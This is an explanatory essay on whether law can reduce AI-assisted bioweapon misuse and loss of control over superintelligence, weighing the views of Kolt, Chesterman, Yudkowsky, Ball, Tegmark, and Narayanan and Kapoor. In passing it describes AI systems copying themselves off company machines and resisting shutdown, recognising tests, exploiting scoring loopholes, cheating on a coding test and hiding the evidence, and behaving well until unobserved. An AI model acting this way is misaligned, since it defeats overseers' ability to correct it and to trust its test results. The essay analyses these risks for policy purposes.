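# Can regulation address existential risk from superintelligent AI as well as narrower harms such as bioweapons?

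## Two kinds of risk and what a law can act on

AI regulation consists of the laws, licences and official standards that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns everyday harms, such as unfair hiring software or leaked personal data. Since 2023 governments have also considered much larger dangers. The declaration from that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, named misuse and problems of control among the risks of the most advanced systems. Also that year, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who take these dangers seriously still disagree about what law can do. A common view is that law can make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help, but cannot contain an AI system far more capable than its makers.

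Suppose a man who studied some biology at university wants to start an epidemic. He asks an AI chatbot how, and when his laboratory work fails, he describes the problem and the chatbot suggests a fix. He orders some of what he needs from commercial suppliers. The chatbot does what he asks, and the harmful intent is entirely his.

Suppose a company trains a system to do AI research, and nobody there means any harm. Training gives the system a slightly different aim from the one the engineers intended. They put it to work inside the company, with access to the company's computers. By the time they notice the difference, the system has copied itself to machines elsewhere, and their attempts to correct it or shut it down fail.

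The man with the chatbot is a case of *misuse*, meaning harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. Some people do want to cause harm on a large scale. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders ran chemical and biological weapons programmes to bring about an apocalypse. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders wanted.

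The company's predicament is a *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

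The worry about control grows with capability. *Superintelligence*, the extreme case, is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), requires superiority "in virtually all domains of interest". Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, includes economically valuable activities as well as cognitive tasks, and Nielsen adds some considerable capacity to act in the physical world. These differences matter in a statute, because a system that outthinks people at everything but cannot move a physical object would meet Bostrom's definition and perhaps fail Nielsen's. The bills that would ban superintelligence also differ on this point.

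An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic risk, a term it uses for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. The paper sorts AI risks by cause and by severity, which debates about regulation often confuse. Misuse and loss of control are causes, whereas "existential" describes a severity. An engineered pandemic could be existential, especially if war and infrastructure failure followed, and some loss-of-control scenarios stop well short of extinction.

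Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. An uncontrolled AI system could use a pathogen against people, or a person could instruct a system to escape its operators. Nielsen goes further, concluding from this kind of overlap that the amount of destructive power a superintelligence would make available matters more than whether a human or a machine uses it. If he is right, a law that kept every superintelligence obedient to its owner would leave much of the danger in place. The distinction between misuse and loss of control is still useful in law, because legislators have to decide whose conduct to forbid.

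A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the computation used to train them or by the developer's revenue. The chatbots most people know run on frontier models, and they can explain a procedure, adapt it to the user's circumstances and help when it goes wrong. A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Researchers have already used one to generate a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. The two kinds of model are becoming harder to distinguish because developers now attach chat interfaces to design tools, and general-purpose AI agents can operate them. *Uplift* is how much either kind of system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has, such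 as internet search.

Access matters as much as capability. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. According to Bengio and colleagues, most biological design tools are open-weight, and only 3% of the 375 tools examined in one survey had any safeguards.

### What a law needs in order to work

To change behavior, a law needs an act it can define, a party it can identify, a way to detect breaches, a penalty that matters to that party, and time to correct mistakes.

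The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that rules must be public, intelligible, reasonably stable and possible to obey. Kolt uses these conditions to examine laws that AI systems might one day write, but they apply just as well to laws about AI. The act of shipping a listed pathogen without a licence is easier to describe in law than the act of building a machine that is too intelligent. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, doubts that law can easily define in computational terms when a machine has come to resemble a human mind. Legislators can instead use a proxy such as a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies. Such a threshold is precise, but training compute tracks capability less closely than it did, because developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training or let them compute for longer when in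 use.

Someone must also be legally responsible for the act. Courts usually trace harm back through a chain of human choices, but Chesterman describes how that chain weakens when an AI system behaves unpredictably. The fault might lie with the programmer, the operator, the manufacturer or something the system learned. A legislature could make the AI system a legal person, as it does with companies. Chesterman objects that this would shield the system's makers from liability and leave a defendant that owns nothing and so cannot pay damages.

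As for detection, no state catches every offender, and most laws get by without it. Gary Becker's economic model of crime, which Kolt cites on this subject, shows why. In its simplest form, a person who cares only about costs and benefits breaks a rule when

*g* > *p* × *s*

where *g* is the gain from the offence, *p* the probability of punishment and *s* the cost of that punishment to the offender. If the authorities punish one offence in ten, they can still deter it with a penalty more than ten times the gain. The arithmetic gives no comfort where the penalty means nothing to the offender, or where society cannot survive even one missed offence.

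Whether a penalty works depends on why its target obeys the law. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin understood law as commands backed by punishment, and Oliver Wendell Holmes advised looking at law through the eyes of a "bad man" who cares only about material consequences. Kolt considers how a state could apply this approach to AI agents by disabling them, confiscating their assets or destroying them. He sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them money, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than themselves, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. H. L. A. Hart offered an alternative view, in which people in a working legal system treat the rules as standards for judging their own conduct, whether or not they face a sanction. An AI system built to do the same might follow the law even when nobody is watching, but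 Kolt regards it as an open question whether anyone can build such a system, or distinguish it from one that merely behaves well when measured. Punishment can also fail to deter people. Nielsen notes that some apocalyptic groups have intended to die in their own attacks.

Lastly, lawmakers need time, because they seldom get a rule right at the first attempt. Societies have mostly let innovation run and repaired the damage afterwards, as with leaded petrol, asbestos and the ozone hole. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to repair the damage or, as Grey and Segerie point out, to learn from the failure. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

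Each need falls on different people and objects in the two scenarios:

| What a law needs | A person uses AI to help make a pathogen | A developer builds a system it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| A definable act | Making the weapon; selling materials without checks; offering an AI model without safeguards | Training or running a system above a set level of computation or capability |
| An identifiable party | The attacker, the AI developer, the suppliers | The developer and its chip or cloud suppliers; the system is not a legal person |
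| A way to detect breaches | Chat records, orders for materials, police work, disease surveillance | Chip purchases, data centres, test results, whistleblowers |
| A sanction that matters | Prison for the attacker; fines or loss of licence for companies | Fines, prison or loss of licence for people and companies; shutdown for the system, if anyone still can |
| Time to correct mistakes | Before release, and to some extent during an outbreak | Before control is lost |

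### Where a rule could act

A biological attack generally has four stages: acquiring knowledge, obtaining materials, producing the agent and releasing it. AI most directly affects the first stage, where a rule could require developers to block dangerous requests or restrict who may use the riskiest design tools. A rule could also control access to materials through *synthesis screening*, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material is made or shipped. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a former colleague. That makes synthesis a possible *chokepoint*, a step that a rule can act on because a dangerous project can hardly avoid it and few suppliers control it.

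Laboratory licensing and safety inspections apply when someone produces a bioweapon. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hinders novices, even with a chatbot's help. Once the weapon is released, criminal law can prevent little more, and the useful measures are those that limit an outbreak: surveillance, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air.

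Initial training of a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Hardware on that scale is hard to hide, so a government could control chip exports or require cloud companies to report large customers. It could also require a licence for training runs above a compute threshold. Both kinds of control may weaken over time, because developers can now spread training across several data centres and cheaply train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Imitation alone does not advance the most capable models, but it does spread their existing capabilities.

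At the testing stage, a rule could require evaluations for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses the model. Bengio and colleagues report that these tests have become less trustworthy because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. After testing, a company may use the model for its own research or programming, which outsiders see little of. Customers get the model only at release. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, a regulator can order it to add filters, monitor users or withdraw access. These measures don't affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

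An outsider who wants to misuse a model generally has to wait for its release, unless they steal it, so a rule that applies at release still takes effect before the harm. Loss of control could begin earlier, during internal use or even testing. In that case, a law whose duties start when a product goes on sale would apply too late.

### Three versions of the claim

Some legal theorists and AI pessimists hold that no law can address superintelligence at all, while others make much weaker claims about the limits of law. As Chesterman sets out the reasoning for the strongest claim, licensing, liability and sanctions "presume enforceability", but a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance. This argument concerns a superintelligence that already exists. To show that no law can help, its defenders must also show that law would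 fail against the companies and engineers who have yet to build one, even though they can be fined or imprisoned as easily as anyone else.

Campaigners for prohibition often make a narrower version of this argument, that ordinary regulation cannot work but a ban could. Ordinary regulation allows an activity under certain conditions, so someone must know which conditions make it safe. A ban doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require a definition of the banned activity that inspectors can apply. It also requires ways to detect and punish violations, just as licensing does. Chesterman points to treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as analogies, and warns that prohibition alone may drive development underground or offshore.

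The weakest version, which many advocates of frontier-AI legislation accept, is that law can reduce both risks, but probably one more than the other. Its supporters usually propose licences for high-risk systems, transparency duties and perhaps an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. They need to explain how large the reduction would be, because a rule that halves the number of attempted attacks would clearly succeed against bioterrorism but might be inadequate against a catastrophe that needs to happen only once.

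Sceptics doubt that superintelligence deserves legislators' attention yet. Brookings argued in July 2025 that it was remote and that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. The argument rested partly on a slowdown in AI progress, but seven months later Bengio and colleagues reported continued gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. The case for prioritising urgent harms does not depend only on a slowdown, because time and money spent on a hypothetical system cannot be spent on harms already under way.

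## The theoretical argument that one risk can be regulated and the other cannot

The claim that law can reach biological misuse but not superintelligence is a comparison, and different writers supply different parts of it. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A biological attack needs a human attacker, whom the state can deter or arrest.
2. The attacker must get past physical chokepoints, such as the purchase of synthetic DNA.
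3. Legislators know which outcome they want to prevent.
4. Partial success is worth having, because every attack that fails spares its victims.
5. Nobody has an agreed test of whether a superintelligence is safe.
6. A superintelligence may defeat the people who oversee it.
7. A serious failure may allow no second attempt.
8. So law can reduce the biological risk but cannot contain superintelligence.

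The premises are one-sided. Four list features that make biological misuse manageable and three list features that make superintelligence frightening, but nothing establishes whether the two risks share these features. For instance, building a superintelligence also requires people, and a pandemic may not allow a second attempt either.

### Deterring attackers and deterring companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for some twenty years, thinks law can constrain the people who would build one. He published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and much of the essay explains why such violence could not stop AI. He wants a law whose penalties people can foresee and avoid, so that an executive who does not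 try to build a superintelligence would not be punished.

On deterrence alone, superintelligence looks easier to regulate than bioweapons. The head of an AI company has a fortune and a career to lose, and the police can easily find him. A member of a doomsday cult may not care about any of that. In Becker's inequality, the loss from punishment, *s*, is large for the executive and perhaps close to zero for the cultist.

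Deterring one would-be attacker prevents an attack, but when a court stops one AI company, its rivals buy the chips it would have bought. Yudkowsky thinks that even Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could not end his company's research by changing his mind, because Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up, its researchers would go to other companies. A law against superintelligence therefore has to deter nearly every developer at once, including those in other countries. This is hard because there are so many developers, and it would be hard even if a superintelligent AI posed no threat to its overseers.

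Lawsuits after the event do little to address either risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a ban on superintelligence but concedes this point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025), a podcast debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark. In Ball's example, someone uses a company's model to cause a pandemic that does $100 trillion in damage. The victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still not recover their losses. A company can lose only what it owns, so it also has no financial reason beforehand to guard against damage beyond that amount.

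### An outcome everyone knows and a test nobody has

Legislators know what a biological attack is, but that doesn't settle which chatbot answers to forbid, because the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the general problem with a fraudulent email in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A request for a persuasive message doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, since the fraud lies in how the sender combines the message with other steps. For this reason, they expect that training models to refuse harmful requests will remain a brittle safeguard, and they would rather stop a bioweapon at the point where someone buys the materials. The forbidden outcome is much easier to identify in an order to a DNA supplier than in a conversation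 with a chatbot.

Ball and Tegmark disagree about whether a law on superintelligence needs to define it. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Ball replies that a ban needs a statutory definition, and that a plausible one would outlaw machines people want. He imagines a future model, which he calls GPT-7, that has solved the great open problems in mathematics and beats every human at coding and legal reasoning. He expects something like it by about 2030 and does not think it would be inherently dangerous.

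Tegmark answers that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It can list the harms that society will not accept and make the developer show that its system is unlikely to cause them. He compares this with nuclear power. As he describes the rule, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. The company can choose any design that meets this limit.

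Ball thinks this misdescribes how safety regulation works. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show many small things that an engineer can check, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than to prove that its aircraft will never crash. He doubts that anyone can write equivalent statements for a system as general as a frontier model.

Ball is right that the test does not exist yet. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown because they know how pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody has comparable figures for a trained neural network, so a developer that claimed a risk below one in 10,000 would mostly be guessing. But Tegmark's rule can work without the test, because a regulator that cannot tell safe designs from dangerous ones can still refuse them all. He expects that no company could currently show that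 a superintelligence is safe, and he is content for the rule to work as a ban until one can.

Tegmark still faces a smaller version of the problem he hoped to avoid. He does not want translation software to face the same scrutiny as a superintelligence, so someone must decide which systems' developers have to make the difficult case that their system is safe. If the regulator sets the threshold too low, it blocks Ball's useful mathematician, but if it sets it too high, the dangerous system gets through along with the translation software. The absence of a safety test makes a law against superintelligence crude and expensive, but doesn't show that the law would fail.

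### Machines that deceive and mistakes that nobody can repair

The worry that an AI could defeat its overseer starts from the fact that models can already often tell a test from real use. Yudkowsky adds that some have cheated on a programming test and then removed the evidence. A far more capable system might behave well until it no longer needed to. If so, a regulator could run every legally required test and learn very little.

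Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and the model cannot prevent this as easily as a human suspect can refuse to talk. Developers can also use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit. Organisations also tend to give a new technology important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

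The robot example deals well with a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well with one that understands them perfectly and behaves because it expects to gain more by waiting. Such a system would pass every trial and be promoted. Narayanan and Kapoor would then rely on defences outside the model, such as limited permissions and hardened infrastructure. Those might be enough for a moderately capable system, but the two sides disagree about whether they would hold against a superintelligence, and neither can test it safely.

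Yudkowsky makes this difficulty the centre of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He begins with spacecraft. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates. A law that depends on an off switch or a recall order has the same weakness, because a mistake can disable the mechanism meant to correct mistakes.

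Yudkowsky argues that a developer needs a theory of how people will survive an AI system that could kill them, but can base it only on experiments that people would survive if they went wrong, which means experiments on weaker systems. He says a weaker system differs from the dangerous one in its abilities and also in its situation, because it can work out that rebellion would fail. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust him with a billion, even though the same person may find only the larger sum worth stealing.

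In the comments on the essay, readers quoted several AI safety researchers who are more hopeful about early experiments, including Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith. According to one reader's summary, these researchers accept that there is a first critical attempt but think developers can learn a good deal before it, for example by studying misbehaviour in weak systems or using those systems to help with safety research. The same reader thought the disagreement was over how much of what developers learn from weak systems stays true of strong ones, which seems right. Yudkowsky's examples show that tests can miss a fatal flaw, but not how often this would happen with AI.

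Lawmakers usually repair damage after it happens, but the lack of a second attempt undermines that approach. Ball defends the American version, in which court cases over actual harms gradually lead to official standards. He expects this to take a decade or more for AI, and when Tegmark questioned him, he accepted that the standards might arrive after superintelligence. Tegmark says that learning from mistakes worked for cars and fire, but that nobody would accept it for hydrogen bombs. He argues that once a technology is powerful enough, the law has to act before the first accident.

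Biology is already regulated partly through advance permission. Laboratories need special facilities and approval before they handle the most dangerous pathogens, because a court judgment cannot undo an infection. So neither the danger of an unrecoverable mistake nor the use of advance permission to prevent one is unique to superintelligence.

### The arithmetic of partial success

The idea that partial success is worth having for one risk but not the other is easier to judge with numbers. The numbers in these two examples are illustrations, not estimates.

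Suppose that twenty people try to make a biological weapon, and that all of them would succeed if nothing stood in their way. Three barriers do stand in their way. The AI model may refuse to help, the DNA supplier may reject the order, and the police may notice the preparations. Each barrier stops 70% of attempts and lets 30% through. If the barriers work independently, the chance of passing all three is

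0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. Twenty attempts then produce 20 × 0.027 = 0.54 successes on average, instead of twenty. None of the barriers is very good, yet together they remove about 97% of the successes.

The result of that calculation depends heavily on the barriers being independent. If the skill that lets someone mislead the chatbot also helps them satisfy the supplier and avoid the police, more attempts will succeed. In the worst case, the 30% who pass the first barrier also pass the other two, so 30% of attempts succeed and the second and third barriers add no protection. The success rate cannot be higher than that, because the chance of passing all three barriers cannot exceed the chance of passing any one of them.

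In a more realistic, intermediate case, two of the twenty attackers can get past every barrier, while each barrier independently lets through four of the other eighteen. The expected number of successes is then 2 + 18 × (4/18)³, or about 2.2, which is four times the earlier figure. An official who tested each barrier separately would not detect this increase, because each would still let through six attempts in twenty, or 30%.

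Now take ten AI developers, each with a 5% chance every year of losing control of a system in a way that nobody can reverse. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer loses control in a given year is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. A law that binds nine of them completely, and reduces their risk to zero, leaves only the tenth. The yearly risk falls to 5%, which would count as a triumph in most areas of regulation. After ten years, however, the remaining developer has had ten chances to lose control, and the accumulated risk is again 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

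| Illustrative case | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, no law | 40% | 99% |
| The law binds nine of them | 5% | 40% |
| The law binds nine, and the tenth's risk doubles | 10% | 65% |

The last row takes into account one of Yudkowsky's objections. If researchers and chips move from the nine regulated companies to the unregulated one, it may advance faster and take greater risks, so the law achieves less than one would expect from counting the regulated companies.

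Yudkowsky says that shutting down 5% of AI research would not produce 5% fewer deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. The example partly supports him. If the tenth developer continues forever with a 5% chance of causing disaster each year, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. But partial compliance also delays disaster, which helps a great deal if the problem can be solved in that time. If researchers discover a reliable method of control after five years and everyone adopts it, the chance that the discovery comes too late is about 92% without the law and about 23% with it.

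The same reasoning applies to some biological weapons. An agent that does not pass from person to person, such as anthrax, harms the people near the attack. Four attacks do roughly four times the damage of one, so cutting the expected number from 20 to 0.54 prevents nearly all of it. But a single release of a contagious pathogen might spread around the world, and a second would add little, so what matters is the probability of at least one success. If twenty people tried every decade, the three barriers would leave a 1 − 0.973²⁰, or about 42%, chance of a pandemic each decade. The premise about partial success therefore distinguishes superintelligence from anthrax quite well, but not from an engineered pandemic.

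An outbreak does leave more room for a response than a superintelligence would, so even after a contagious pathogen is released, its spread could be limited. A superintelligence might deliberately interfere with attempts to stop it, which a virus cannot do.

### Whether chips are easier to watch than laboratories

Superintelligence may be easier to regulate than bioweapons, the opposite of what the argument claims. A small biological laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building and looks much like the many laboratories that do harmless work. It draws little electricity, and most of its equipment has legitimate uses. Frontier training needs large data centres that use enormous amounts of power, which would surely be easier for inspectors to find.

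The chips are also scarce. Yudkowsky points out that Nvidia was worth $4.5 trillion in April 2026 because customers wanted more AI chips than it could sell. He argues that chips limit AI development, since land for data centres is plentiful and researchers and companies are replaceable. MIRI has drafted a treaty that would gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. The idea developed from Yudkowsky's 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called on governments to track every graphics processor sold.

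Such a rule would not restrict most people, because they have no plans to build data centres costing billions of dollars. Yudkowsky compares it with the control of nuclear weapons. Governments slowed their spread for decades through treaties and inspections, without giving the inspectors power over everyone's daily life. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s had believed that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons.

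Biological misuse does not depend on a single resource of this kind. Governments can require suppliers to check DNA orders, but the relevant knowledge is spread across textbooks and thousands of trained people. Open-weight models add to the problem because a government that supervises their training still cannot control later copies. If regulating a risk depends on having a chokepoint, frontier training has a better one than biology.

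The main reply is that this advantage will not last. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. As the cost falls, more people can train models in smaller facilities, and inspectors have to watch more places more closely. They expect this effort to end in either failure or increasingly draconian surveillance. Ball raised a related doubt in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, arguing that legal thresholds based on training compute would become outdated and that rules applying to companies as a whole would be better.

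How fast the advantage disappears depends on how quickly compute needs fall. If the number of chips required for a given capability halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 after ten years. Treaty inspectors could easily find an installation of 100,000 chips but would probably miss one of 100. Yudkowsky wants to halt all further increases in AI capability, and halting large experiments might also slow the discovery of methods that need less compute. But a clever researcher could make some of those discoveries with a modest computer.

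Falling costs are a better objection to a permanent ban than to a temporary one. Training the first superintelligence would presumably take an unusual amount of hardware, even if later imitators needed much less. Chip controls could therefore delay the first one, but they would become steadily less able to stop the rest. This is enough to reject the claim that superintelligence has no chokepoint. Governments would still have to use the time well, because each year of delay would be harder to enforce than the last.

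### What each camp wants from the law

Tegmark wants one safety standard for both harms. He would sort AI systems into classes, as medicines are, and require stronger evidence of safety for those with more dangerous abilities. A developer in a higher class would have to show that its model would not teach terrorists to make bioweapons and that people could keep it under control. Independent experts would then weigh the benefits against the risks. He thinks companies would compete to meet the standard, as drug companies do when they spend heavily on clinical trials. Most AI products would carry on much as before, but the race to superintelligence would stop until someone could make the case for it, and he would rather wait twenty years for that than get it wrong in three.

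Tegmark's favourite example is thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea and that caused severe birth defects. He says a law against medicines that damage babies' limbs would have been useless, because the next drug might damage their kidneys. A better rule, he argues, makes the company test for side effects that nobody has predicted. He greatly overstates the number of American victims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declined to approve the drug, and most of the affected families lived in other countries. But the actual history supports his argument better than his version does, because it shows a regulator preventing a harm that it had not specifically predicted.

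Ball thinks the FDA is a warning as well as a model. It approves medicines largely on the results of trials in big groups of patients, which made sense when doctors thought a disease was roughly the same in everyone. Researchers now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's and may need an individual treatment. The old system handles such treatments badly, and the organisations that run large trials have an interest in keeping it. Ball fears that an AI regulator created now would lock in today's assumptions in the same way, and told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency". For instance, lawmakers might concentrate on rogue AI and later find that the real problem was a few companies with too much power.

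AI will threaten many jobs and businesses, and he also worries that the people affected would try to use a general licensing power to protect themselves. He would worry little about a panel that had to decide only whether a model might take over the world, but he expects that a real panel would soon be deciding whether the model might cause unemployment, and that it would block useful products.

For biological misuse, Ball prefers several imperfect defences. He recalled that people in government would describe their options as "a series of 95% solutions" because a perfect one did not exist. Most developers would follow sensible practices, intelligence agencies would look for the malicious ones, DNA companies would screen their customers and orders, and disease surveillance would detect some of what got through. He accepts that a determined person might still succeed, but he thinks ruling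 that out would require massive government intrusion into private life. Three independent defences that each stopped 95% of attempts would let through only one in 8,000, but if the same people could pass all three, as many as one in twenty might get through.

Ball treats the two risks differently because he can trace a path from a model's abilities to a pandemic but says he has seen no comparably concrete path to human extinction. This reason has little to do with the limits of law. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harms from AI, because he was not convinced that bigger models would acquire dangerous biological skills. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that could reason through problems step by step and did much better in biology and other sciences. That made the path to a pandemic concrete for him, and in 2025 he supported a narrower successor, SB 53. If someone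 designed a convincing test for extinction risk, he thinks AI companies would probably run it without a law.

This standard of evidence is reasonable for harms that arrive gradually. Its weakness, as Tegmark repeatedly argues, is that the most convincing evidence of a loss of control might be the loss of control itself. But Tegmark's standard gives governments very little guidance about which alarming possibilities they can ignore.

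Different estimates of probability do not fully explain the disagreement, although the debate's host thought they did. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if AI continued to have no equivalent of the FDA. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01%, although he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. But Ball did think superintelligence was likely, and told Wiblin that he gave some form of it an 80–90% chance of arriving within twenty years. The two also came close on policy. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only that a company make a quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government. Ball had already said that a narrow vote on whether a model might take over the world would not worry him, though he would not support it. They disagree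 about whether legislators could keep such a law narrow and whether anyone could supply the evidence it would require.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think that a standard of this kind falls far short. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI says that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all. On the companion website to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two men answer the question *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) by saying that it depends on how and how soon governments act. They say they often meet policymakers in Washington who assume that the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will solve the problem, so each group is relying on the other to do the difficult part.

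They want the halt to be international because a superintelligence would not stay in the country that built it. Yudkowsky writes that if only Iceland allowed the necessary data centres, a system built there could still kill people everywhere else. Governments would have to enforce the rule against countries that refused to sign, and he accepts that this could mean a conventional airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed. He would apply the rule even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and argues that stating the threat clearly in advance would make a strike less likely.

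These measures are proportionate if superintelligence almost certainly means extinction. Otherwise, they create a serious risk of war to prevent something that might never have happened. A reviewer for Lawfare concluded that the book's central thesis "remains unproven", because the risk of extinction depends on open questions. The case for an enforced halt therefore depends on showing that disaster is nearly certain, whereas licensing or testing can be justified at a much lower probability.

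Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual conception of superintelligence, which the other camps share, is incoherent because intelligence is not a single scale on which one can place a mouse, a person and a machine. For them, power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters instead. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. AI is another such tool, and in the two writers' view it won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

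They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, so rejecting the word "superintelligence" does not remove the danger. They want to use audits, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns to stop capable systems from acquiring power, and they expect businesses to cooperate because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system with the wrong aims causes a disaster, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

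Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from whatever goes wrong. Some measures would help on almost any view of AI, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other policies reduce one danger and worsen the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Publishing open-weight models would give more people the tools to defend themselves, but it could also release a system that nobody can control. They recommend that governments pursue openness cautiously for now and be ready to change course, but that change would come too late for any open-weight model already released.

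## Trials and tests of how much AI helps with biological weapons

Dean Ball changed his mind about biological risk because of o1's skill at biology. But a model can be good at biology without making an attack more likely, because its user still has to understand the answer, do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. The case for restricting what AI models can do in biology depends on how much they help that user succeed. Researchers can measure part of this by giving volunteers a safer version of the work, letting half of them use AI, and counting how many in each group succeed, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on losing control of a superintelligence.

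Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from weaker designs. This table ranks the main ones by how well they isolate the effect of AI on a person's chance of success.

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | How often people with AI complete physical tasks, compared with people without it | Obtaining materials; models released since |
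| Planning exercise | How good a written plan people produce with AI, compared with people without it | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Expert probing, or red-teaming | Specialists' opinion of the help a model gives | Usually, a comparison with people who lack the model |
| Knowledge test | The model's own score on a set of questions | The user |
| Records of real use | Who asks for help, and with what | What they could have done without it; users whom nobody detects |

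The ranking does not reflect how old the evidence is, and the best-designed studies tend to be the most out of date. A developer can give every new model a knowledge test before release, but a laboratory trial takes months, and people are using newer models by the time its results appear.

### Knowledge tests and planning exercises

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment might have failed, all developed and reviewed by virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full set and gives a new AI model's results on the 107 that don't require an image. The questions avoid explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows knowledge that might be relevant to misuse. The report warns against reading such a score as the ability to carry out an attack from start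 to finish.

Frontier models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. But on a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts regard as potential weapons, each specialist answered only a subset of the questions while the model answered all of them, so the human and model scores are not strictly comparable.

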